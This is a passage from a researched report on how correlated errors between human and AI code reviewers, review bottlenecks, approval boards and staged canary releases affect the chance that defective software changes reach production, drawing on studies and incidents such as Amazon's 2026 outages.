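For a team that makes five defective changes a week, two independent reviewers would let one through every five weeks. If both reviewers miss the same 13% of defective changes, one gets through about every 11 days. A team that measures each reviewer separately and multiplies the two miss rates would not detect this difference.

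### Evidence that checkers share mistakes

The classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently used human programmers. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same program without consulting one another. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and was then run on a million more.

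Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

Many of the shared mistakes were easy to make. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. More than one programmer remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and several of these shared faults were in the program written by the student with the most experience of this kind of software. Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one small problem and might not extend to others.

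*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in the main trial of a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

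Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical error. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they used the circle that passes through all three, which is much too big when the points form a wide, flat triangle.

Changing the programming language or the agent didn't solve the problem. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had both failed at least once, the two programs failed exactly the same tests.

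Ron and colleagues nonetheless recommend combining programs, because a majority vote among three reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program that accounted for more than half of all failures. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, in which 71 models answered the same multiple-choice questions on general knowledge instead of code. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

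Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key, since good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. The measure also reflects how alike the wrong answers are, whereas the formula depends on how often two models are wrong about the same thing. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models, which is more relevant to code review. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company as the grader. An AI reviewer may likewise approve code containing a mistake it would have made itself.

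### AI code review in use

Field studies of AI code review mostly measure how often developers act on the AI's comments. *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) covers a company where an AI tool had reviewed 1,568 pull requests in three projects. Developers marked 73.8% of the tool's comments as resolved, and most of those surveyed saw a minor improvement in code quality. Developers also reported faulty reviews and irrelevant comments, and the average time to close a pull request rose from just under six hours to more than eight. Factors other than the tool may have caused the increase, and the trend differed between projects.

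*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools on GitHub. Developers acted on some tools' comments far more often than on others', and were more likely to act on short comments that included a piece of code.

Neither measure shows how many defects the tools kept out of production. A comment that leads someone to rename a variable counts as much as one that prevents an outage, and a developer may act on a comment that is wrong. To find d, a company would have to trace production faults back to the pull requests that introduced them and check whether the AI reviewer had warned about those faults.

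As a team's code improves, a larger share of an AI reviewer's warnings will be false, even if the reviewer is as good as before. Suppose it flags 80% of defective changes and 10% of sound ones. If five changes in 100 are defective, it raises four correct warnings and between nine and ten false ones, so about 30% of its warnings are right. If only one change in 100 is defective, about 7% are right.

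In spring 2026, a defect in Anthropic's coding tool passed a long series of checks. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released a change on 26 March to save costs when users returned to a session after more than an hour. The tool was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, and users found the model forgetful and repetitive.

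The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April. The company does not say whether AI wrote the change.

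Anthropic later ran its AI reviewer on the same pull requests, this time with access to all the relevant code. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, Anthropic set up the test after it knew the bug was there, and it sells the models. It also gives no figure for false alarms.

The bug arose where three parts of the system met, and Anthropic now plans to give its AI reviewer code from additional repositories. A person and a model can both miss a defect if they are given only part of the relevant code, even if they think very differently.

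A second fault got through because the tests were too narrow. In April, Anthropic added an instruction for the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

### Choosing checkers that miss different things

For two checkers of different kinds, the formula becomes:

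E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances that the first and second checkers miss a given defect. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same defects tend to be hard for both checkers to catch, and negative if the defects that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other.

Suppose the bank can add one of two checkers to the AI reviewer that misses 5% of easy defects and 80% of hard ones. A better model of the same kind misses 2% of the easy defects and 60% of the hard ones, or 13.6% overall. A completely different kind of check misses 24% of the defects that are easy for the reviewer but only 4% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Adding the better model lets 9.7% of defects get past both checks, compared with only 1.6% for the different check, even though the different check is less accurate by itself.

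Using a model from another company is the easiest way to look for such differences. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that different models tend to produce different types of bug on the same task, which suggests that they may also notice different ones. But Ron and colleagues found identical failures across agents, and Kim and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as accuracy improves. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a similar, older concern about human-written programs, that debugging can make each version more reliable while making the versions less diverse.

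The alternative model may also be much weaker. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the best model wrote fully correct programs about 80% of the time, while the worst did so less than 30% of the time. A team can test a pair of reviewers by giving both the same past defects, mixed with correct changes, and counting how many defects both miss. Planted faults would also work, though they may be easier to spot than real ones.

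Another remedy is to have the model write tests from a specification without seeing the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried this with ten real bugs from a Java library. Five models received a plain-language requirement and wrote an oracle from it, which is the part of a test that decides whether the result is correct. Their oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program's actual behaviour, so they did not simply copy the faults. The sample is small, and the researchers wrote each requirement after comparing the faulty code with its fix, so they knew which behaviour mattered. A bank that writes its requirements before it knows about a fault may leave out the one that would expose it.

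Programmers and testers can also make the same mistakes if they work from the same specification. The specification that Ron and colleagues used was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and some of the agents' programs failed because of it.

Checks that don't rely on a model are less likely to repeat its mistakes. A compiler ignores comments, however convincing, and Meta's simple program for removing comments corrected an error that a language model kept making. Such checks are narrow, and somebody has to think of each one in advance. The bank could replay the traffic from its last payday, including the slow responses from the fraud check, and block any change that holds more than one transfer in a thousand. That would stop the faulty change even if the specification gave two seconds and both the engineer and the AI reviewer had approved it.

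## What human reviewers catch and miss

Many organisations require a person to approve a change before it merges, whatever the tests and AI reviewers have found. That person mostly reads text on a review page, which shows the deleted and added lines, a few unchanged lines around them, the author's description and the test results. The page seldom shows how the program behaves under real traffic.

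In the bank example, the second engineer sees a 10 changed to a 2 and a few new lines that hold a transfer when no answer arrives. Whether two seconds is safe depends on how slow the fraud check gets on payday, and the records of those delays are in a monitoring system she has no reason to open. A colleague who was on call last payday might remember them, but anyone else could understand every line and still approve the change.

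Reviewers can find some faults by reading the code, at least in principle. The safety check in Azure's West US region examined devices one at a time, and a careful reviewer could have asked what would happen if a request listed both paths. The lock contention in Microsoft 365's gateway was much harder to see because it depended on the number of processor cores and the mix of traffic. Reviewers can also miss what an author left out. If an engineer renames a function but forgets to update a program that uses it, that program won't appear in the change under review.

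### What review finds

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) interviewed and surveyed Microsoft staff and classified 570 comments from their code reviews. Managers and developers most often said they reviewed code to find defects. But only about one comment in seven was about a defect, and most of those concerned small logical errors, such as a case the programmer had overlooked. Comments about making the code clearer or tidier were twice as common as comments about defects.

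Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, also at Microsoft, reported in the 2015 paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that roughly 15% of review comments were about possible defects. The title goes too far, since an occasional comment may prevent an outage, and engineers may take more care when they know a colleague will read their work. A second person also learns how the code works by reviewing it, which is useful when somebody has to repair it urgently.

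Some evidence suggests that the depth of review matters more than whether a review took place. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied components of three open-source projects. They estimated that components with low review coverage had up to two extra defects after release, and that those with low review participation had up to five. These are correlations, and neglect of a component might explain both its poor reviews and its extra defects.

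Reviewing speed also matters. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) found that reviews worked better at 200 lines an hour or slower, based on records from a training course in which engineers reviewed their own programs. Smart Bear, a company that sells review software, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco and recommended reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because reviewing one's own coursework is quite different from reviewing a stranger's change to a payments system.

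Still, these figures suggest how much time large AI-written changes take to review. At 200 lines an hour, a 60-line change takes 18 minutes and a 500-line change takes two and a half hours. In Kraishan's data on public projects, the typical pull request from Claude Code changed 495 lines, and the median wait for a first human review, among those that got one, was 12.6 hours. For the other four agents, whose typical changes were 61 to 96 lines, the median wait was one to four hours.

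In that data, Copilot's pull requests drew the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each, yet their revert rate was about twice that of Codex's, which typically drew one or two quick reviews. Reviewers presumably spend more effort on changes that look troublesome, so a simple comparison can make thorough review appear useless or even harmful. The review records are also incomplete, covering 51% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5% of Codex's.

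### Automation bias

People tend to check machines less carefully as they come to rely on them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, explains why this is hard to avoid. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator. The operator then gets less practice but has to take over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge also cited evidence that even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for much more than half an hour when watching for rare events.

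*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments, many of them in simulated aircraft cockpits and control rooms. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures. Automation bias means relying on automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. Complacency was most common when people had several tasks at once. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

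Code review meets most of these conditions. If 2% of changes are defective and a reviewer handles ten a day, she sees about one defective change a week. If she approved every change without reading it, she would be right 98% of the time and might not find out about her mistakes for months.

Few experiments have directly tested how AI-written reviews affect people reviewing code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 experienced developers to review programs, sometimes with an AI-written review as a starting point. Developers with the AI review focused on the parts of the code it mentioned. They reported more minor problems than developers without it, but the number of serious problems they reported was no higher, and they saved no time. A reviewer who reads the AI's comments first may therefore check the code less independently than one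 who reads them last.

By contrast, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, describe an eye-tracking experiment in which developers who knew that AI had written a piece of code searched and checked more than those who didn't. The developers who knew found the work more mentally demanding but did better on some tasks. So automation bias is not inevitable, and labelling AI-written code may help. The benefit could fade in a company where nine changes in ten carry the label, because reviewers could no longer use it to decide where to look harder. People also tend to work more carefully in a laboratory than they do on the job.

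Bainbridge's worry about lost practice has some support as well. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those who didn't, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. The study covered only one session, so it cannot show what happens over a career. But reviewers usually learn to spot faults by writing and repairing code, so a company that gives most of that work to AI may have fewer good reviewers in ten years.

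### A queue of reviews

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer has limited hours. Suppose she can complete ten reviews a day on average, changes arrive at random times, and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to completed review is:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of reviews she can complete per day and λ is the number of changes that arrive per day. With eight arrivals a day, W is 1 / (10 − 8), or half a day.

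| Arrivals per day | Share of time she is busy | Average time to completion | Changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | 100% | No stable average | Grows by 2 a day |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day, a rise of only 19%, quadruples the delay. The reviewer cannot save idle time for later, so she needs free time after a busy spell to catch up. A fifth of her time is free at eight arrivals a day, but only a twentieth is free at 9.5. Above ten a day, the backlog keeps growing.

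Real teams share the work among several people and let urgent changes jump the queue, so the exact delays will differ. More importantly, people under pressure review faster. If the reviewer halves the time she spends on each change, she can complete 20 a day. With 16 arriving a day, each change then takes only a quarter of a day on average to get through review. A manager who watches the delay would conclude that review had improved, although each change got half the attention. In the formula for expected harm, N has doubled and d has probably fallen.

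### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on how reviewers cope comes from one company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the firm's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

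To estimate the effect of AI, the study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they began using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This removes anything that affected everyone equally, such as pressure to meet the target. But if an ambitious developer started using AI and working longer hours in the same month, the estimate would still include the effect of the longer hours.

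The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. It is less certain how much of this increase came from AI. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, one of which could be due to chance. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first started using AI, and most of the gain came after months of use.

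The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller rise could be chance. Banks and telephone companies have older systems, so they might gain less than this firm did.

Over the study, the company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The way the company reviewed code changed considerably:

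| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the shift because the number of pull requests also roughly tripled. If the earlier shares applied in early 2025, then of every 100 pull requests, 39 got a human comment and 11 got no human review. For every 100 pull requests in that period, the same team later had 310, of which about 65 got a human comment and 99 got no human review. Reviewers commented on more pull requests in total, but nine times as many got no human review.

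The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Those silent approvals leave no evidence of what she checked. She may have read good changes closely and had nothing to add, but a small change in code quality would hardly explain why she commented on no more pull requests as her workload doubled.

AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than the same developer's other work of similar size. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. Among merged changes that got a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at its peak, and 73 hours in 2026. The delay across all changes fell faster because a growing share merged without a written comment. Late in the study, the company began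 to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

### Flat merge and revert rates

Reverts might be expected to rise if thinner review had let through much more bad code, but He et al. found no such rise. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and the share that merged drifted from 91% to 85%, which they consider essentially flat. They also checked whether developers had to fix their own AI-written changes. Within a week of such a change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these developers seem to have been busier in general.

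This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it has several possible explanations, and the study does not show which is correct. AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer caught, or the code may have improved. Human review may also never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, so reducing it would have little effect on the revert rate.

The measures also have gaps that matter for critical software. Without incident records, He and colleagues counted a revert after a typing error the same as one after a day-long outage. They also counted the pull requests that were reverts without tracing each one to the change it undid. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell a little, but the number of reverts rose because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests.

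He and colleagues describe the firm as a near-ideal setting for AI, with no limit on spending and many new repositories, so its gains in output are probably larger than most companies would see. The strain on its reviewers may be more typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other changes, which the paper takes as a sign of reduced attention. Longer changes would also lower this rate, even if reviewers wrote as many comments on each change. Among "fleet operators", whose name suggests they run many agents at once, the share of changes with a formal human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories active throughout the period, it fell only to about 40%.

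That paper found a smaller problem with AI-written changes in general. They were less likely than other changes to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. A few very productive contributors may account for most of the gap.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Newcomers and others with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true for human-written code. This is worrying because people who don't know a system well are the least able to notice that an AI tool has misunderstood it, though they may also have chosen easier tasks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026)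 found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, even though those from four of the five agents drew more comments. He and colleagues found delays instead, perhaps because open-source maintainers can ignore a change they don't want, while a coworker usually has to deal with it.

### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026, Amazon's retail business became the main public example in arguments about AI and code review. Its website and app had four severe incidents within about a week, according to the Financial Times. News coverage often conflated two of them.

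On 2 March, Amazon customers saw wrong delivery times. Internal documents obtained by Business Insider linked the incident to Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q. This appears to be the incident that Amazon attributes to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In Parasuraman and Manzey's terms, this was an error of commission. A code reviewer who trusted the same wiki might not have caught it.

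The incident on 5 March was much larger. For almost six hours, customers could not check out or see account details and prices. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment and has not linked it to AI. Business Insider reported about 120,000 lost orders in the first incident and 6.3 million in the second. It also reported that the change behind the second incident had bypassed Amazon's formal procedure for documenting and approving changes, so the outage provides little evidence of how well reviewers read code.

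The dispute concerns a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March. According to a Financial Times story reposted by SoylentNews, the note described a "trend of incidents" with a high blast radius and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper had seen two versions of the note and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

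Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and says the meeting was a routine weekly review. It also notes that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's denial covers a few outages within one week, while the deleted line described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon could be right about that week even if AI contributed to earlier incidents. An "AI-assisted change" could also include code that an engineer wrote by hand after taking an AI tool's advice. Without the incident reports, outsiders cannot tell how many earlier incidents there were or whether AI caused any of them. The Financial Times also reported engineers' complaints that job cuts had left them with more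 incidents that needed urgent attention. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the outages.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon imposed a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 of the systems that most directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. These rules seem to have applied to all changes, whether or not AI was involved, which is consistent with Amazon's denial that it made special rules for AI. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a narrower denial, in which Amazon denies that senior engineers must approve every AI-assisted change.

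The 90 days would have ended in June 2026, and Amazon does not appear to have published any results. Any results would be hard to interpret, because a company tends to announce a reset after an unusually bad run, and the following months would probably be better even if it changed nothing. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers lack the same information about production.

*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) publishes a memo that Amazon sent its engineers in October about measuring AI's effect on their work. The memo calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed and warns that using them as targets could do harm, though it also claims that they correlate well with the results Amazon cares about. A target for reviews would be especially easy to meet without reviewing carefully, because approving a change without comment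 takes seconds and counts as one review.

### Approval boards

Members of a change advisory board usually see a summary of the change and its risks, so they have even less direct evidence of how the program behaves than a reviewer who reads the code.

In its 2021 study, the FCA questioned whether boards that approved over 90% of major changes were effective. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether they were. So few changes led to an incident that a board could in theory stop every bad one by rejecting 5% of changes, if it knew which ones to reject. Even a board that rejects nothing may attach conditions to its approvals or lead engineers to prepare more carefully.

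DORA's 2019 survey, *Accelerate State of DevOps*, found no evidence that a more formal approval process went with a lower change failure rate. Organisations that needed approval from an outside board or senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be among the slowest and least stable performers. Organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards, so the survey does not prove that boards do harm. But if boards prevented many failures, one might expect some sign of it in the survey.

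Boards can also make changes riskier by delaying them. If a board meets once a week, a change waits three and a half days on average, and several teams' changes may then go out together. When something breaks, engineers have more possible causes to investigate. The FCA found that firms with smaller and more frequent releases had a higher share of successful changes.

Board review is easier to justify when the risk lies between teams. Two changes that are each safe alone can be dangerous when made on the same night, and the engineers who review one may not know about the other. DORA recommends that colleagues review individual changes, supported by automated checks, while boards concentrate on coordination and improving the process. The 5 March outage suggests that the deployment system should also refuse a change of that size without a second approval, since no meeting can enforce that.

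### What makes review work

The simplest way to improve review is to keep changes small. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues reported in *Modern Code Review* (2018) that the median change at Google altered 24 lines and the median review took less than four hours. However, a reviewer who sees a change split into five pieces may miss how they interact. Splitting works best when each piece makes sense by itself, for example when an engineer renames a function everywhere in one change and alters what it does in the next. AI agents can produce such a series as easily as one large change if asked.

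A reviewer's experience with the code matters at least as much. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) studied 1.5 million review comments at Microsoft. Reviewers who had reviewed a file before made useful comments about twice as often as those seeing it for the first time, and the share of useful comments fell as changes touched more files. For the bank's change, the right reviewer is someone who has dealt with the fraud check during a busy period, even if a more senior engineer is free sooner.

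Evidence attached to the change can supply some of what the text lacks. The engineer could include a chart of fraud-check response times from the last payday and the number of transfers that would have exceeded the new limit. If the number is 400,000, the reviewer doesn't need to imagine the problem. The evidence should come from measurements where possible, because an AI tool's written assurance that two seconds is safe would mostly be another claim for the reviewer to take on trust.

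Even so, no company can have an expert spend an hour on every change. Kraishan argues that researchers should study how to route and prioritise agents' pull requests, because reviewers' attention is becoming the scarce resource. In the queue model, if a reviewer who can complete ten reviews a day receives 9.5 changes a day and sends a fifth of them elsewhere, the average delay falls from two days to about 0.4 days. The delay would fall by less if she sent away the changes she could have reviewed quickly.

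Meta routes code changes using a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change (a "diff" at Meta) is to cause a severe incident. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models on past changes and the incidents they had caused. Holding back 10% of changes at random would catch about 10% of the severe faults. Holding back the 10% that a conventional statistical model rated riskiest caught 28%, and using the best language model's ratings instead caught about 42%. Meta has since used the score to let engineers make lower-risk changes during sensitive periods when it once froze all changes.

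A low risk score doesn't make a change safe. In an invented example, ten of a company's 10,000 changes would cause a severe incident. The 1,000 changes that the model rates riskiest contain about four of those ten, so most of the severe incidents still come from the other 9,000. Experts who examine the riskiest 1,000 find only one dangerous change in 250, which again makes it hard to stay alert.

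The scores also depend on past incidents. A model trained on human-written changes may misjudge AI-written ones, and a change with a latent defect counts as harmless until the defect causes an incident. The bank's change alters one setting and a few lines, so a model that relies heavily on size would probably rate it as low risk. A simple rule could require the on-call team to review any change to a payments time limit. The team would catch what the model missed, provided someone remembered to take payday into account.

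## Releasing changes in stages and undoing them

A defect that tests and reviewers miss may still do little harm if it reaches few users and engineers remove it quickly. Suppose a fault stops service for 1% of a bank's customers for 10 minutes. Averaged over all customers, that is 0.1 minutes each. If the fault stops service for everyone for six hours, the average is 360 minutes, or 3,600 times as much, because it affects 100 times as many customers for 36 times as long.

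The real difference may be greater, because harm often grows faster than the length of the failure. After a ten-minute failure, most customers try their payment again, but after six hours, shops have lost sales and some wages are late. Staged release and rollback reduce H, the average harm from each escaped defect, but not the number of defects that escape.

### From a few users to everyone

Many companies try a change on a close copy of production first. At Meta, new versions run on servers that receive duplicates of real traffic. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), a paper on the company's release checks, calls these servers an inexpensive place to find obvious defects, but says they cannot fully reproduce production's scale, hardware mix or load on other systems. The change then goes to a few production machines or one small region.

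Choosing which users get a change first involves a trade-off. A random 1% of customers resembles the rest, so its results are a fair guide to how the change will affect everyone else. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, instead sends new software to its employees' traffic first, then to free users, and then to everyone else (Cloudflare, *Code Orange*, 2025). This protects paying customers, but employees and free users may never use the faulty feature.

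Engineers compare the canary with a control group that still runs the old version. Comparing it with yesterday's results would be misleading, because traffic changes from hour to hour. If a card network slows down during the release, both groups slow down, and the engineers can see that the new version is not the cause.

They also have to decide what to measure. *Best practices for configuring canary*, part of the documentation for the open-source release tool Spinnaker, recommends starting with response time, errors and how close the machines are to full capacity. In the bank example, all three could look normal on payday, because holding a transfer is quick, produces no error and uses little computing power. The bank would need to count held transfers as well.

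After a waiting period, often called bake time, the change goes to more users, perhaps 10%, then half, then all. If a measurement crosses an agreed limit, the release stops and the old version returns. Cloudflare requires each team to define its measurements, release plan and response to failure in advance, and its software starts the rollback automatically. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that somebody must have explicit authority to stop a canary release. Otherwise, engineers may spend the first half hour of a failure looking for a manager to approve stopping it.

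There is little good evidence on how many failures staged releases prevent. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation app, estimated canary releases could prevent a quarter of its incidents, but that figure is older and is the company's own. At CloudKitchens, over 80% of service releases now use canaries, which Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, recommend partly as protection against faulty AI-written code. They had not yet seen code quality fall at the company, and credited careful human inspection.

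### How much a small canary can detect

Suppose 0.1% of payments normally fail and a new version doubles the rate to 0.2%. In a canary of 2,000 payments, the old version would produce about two failures and the new one about four. By chance, either version could easily produce either number.

To find out how many requests are enough, engineers choose two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, often 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, often 80%. With those choices, each group needs about

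n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests, where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, n is about 23,500, and even then one such fault in five gets through.

The table applies the formula to the hypothetical bank with a million payments a day. A 1% canary handles 10,000 of them.

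| Normal failure rate | Rate with the fault | Payments needed in each group | Time in a 1% canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,060 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,900 | 7 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 2.4 days |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.65 million | 165 days |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 days |

A canary is therefore good at finding severe faults but poor at finding rare ones. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* likewise describes a canary as large enough to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but too small to detect subtle effects, which have to wait for later stages. Real canaries may need more requests than the formula gives, because the formula treats each request as independent. If one customer's phone retries a failed payment 50 times, those 50 failures provide much less evidence than 50 independent ones.

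Customers in the canary are exposed to any fault while engineers wait for the full sample, so engineers want to check the results as they arrive and stop early. But if they check ten times and stop at the first result that would be significant in a single test, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Sequential tests prevent this increase by requiring stronger evidence at each check. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a sequential test at Netflix that allows software to monitor a canary continuously and stop it at any moment, without raising the false-alarm rate above the chosen level.

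Measuring more things also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound release has a 64% chance of failing at least one. According to New Relic, a monitoring company, a Google engineer describes planning a canary as a trade-off between time, size and measurements. A longer canary slows releases, a larger one exposes more users, and extra measurements can add noise.

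False alarms matter more as the number of releases grows. If a test wrongly stops 5% of sound releases, a team that makes ten releases a week would have one false alarm every two weeks, and a team that makes 200 would have ten a week. Engineers who keep finding nothing wrong may start to override the test.

### Switches, separate groups and saved settings

Teams usually combine staged release with other ways of limiting or undoing a change, such as feature flags. A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the program runs. The bank could install its new timeout code on every server with the flag off, then turn the flag on for 1% of customers. If transfers start to pile up, an engineer can turn the flag off without reinstalling anything.

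Flags also add risks. Ten independent on/off flags allow 1,024 combinations, and no team will test them all. Changing a flag also changes the production system. In May 2025, a configuration change at Google mistakenly disabled a flag in its computing service, and customers had problems for 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025).

Canary users often share databases and other systems with everyone else, so a faulty release to a small group can still affect all customers. If a new version sends 50 times as many queries as the old one, a 1% canary raises the load on a shared database by about half, and every customer may notice. Dividing servers into isolated groups, each with its own copy of the systems it needs, prevents this. With 20 equal groups, a faulty release to one of them affects 5% of customers, even if it destroys everything in that group. Cloudflare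 has begun to divide its systems this way. Its service for running customers' own programs now has independent copies for different groups of customers, and free customers get each update first.

The same sharing can cause problems before a release begins. *FIRE* (2026) deals with experiments that run a proposed change against real systems while reviewers are still considering it. Replayed calls from the experiment can reach a shared service alongside real traffic, and a canary cannot prevent this because it starts later.

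When a program can't load new settings, it can return to its last-known-good configuration, a saved copy of the last settings that worked. Azure's gateways did this in September 2026. If no saved copy exists, the designers have to choose between failing open, which lets requests through without the broken check, and failing closed, which blocks them. For the bank's fraud check, that means either sending transfers unchecked or holding them all. Old settings are also risky because last week's list of blocked cards doesn't include a card stolen yesterday.

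### New data for old code

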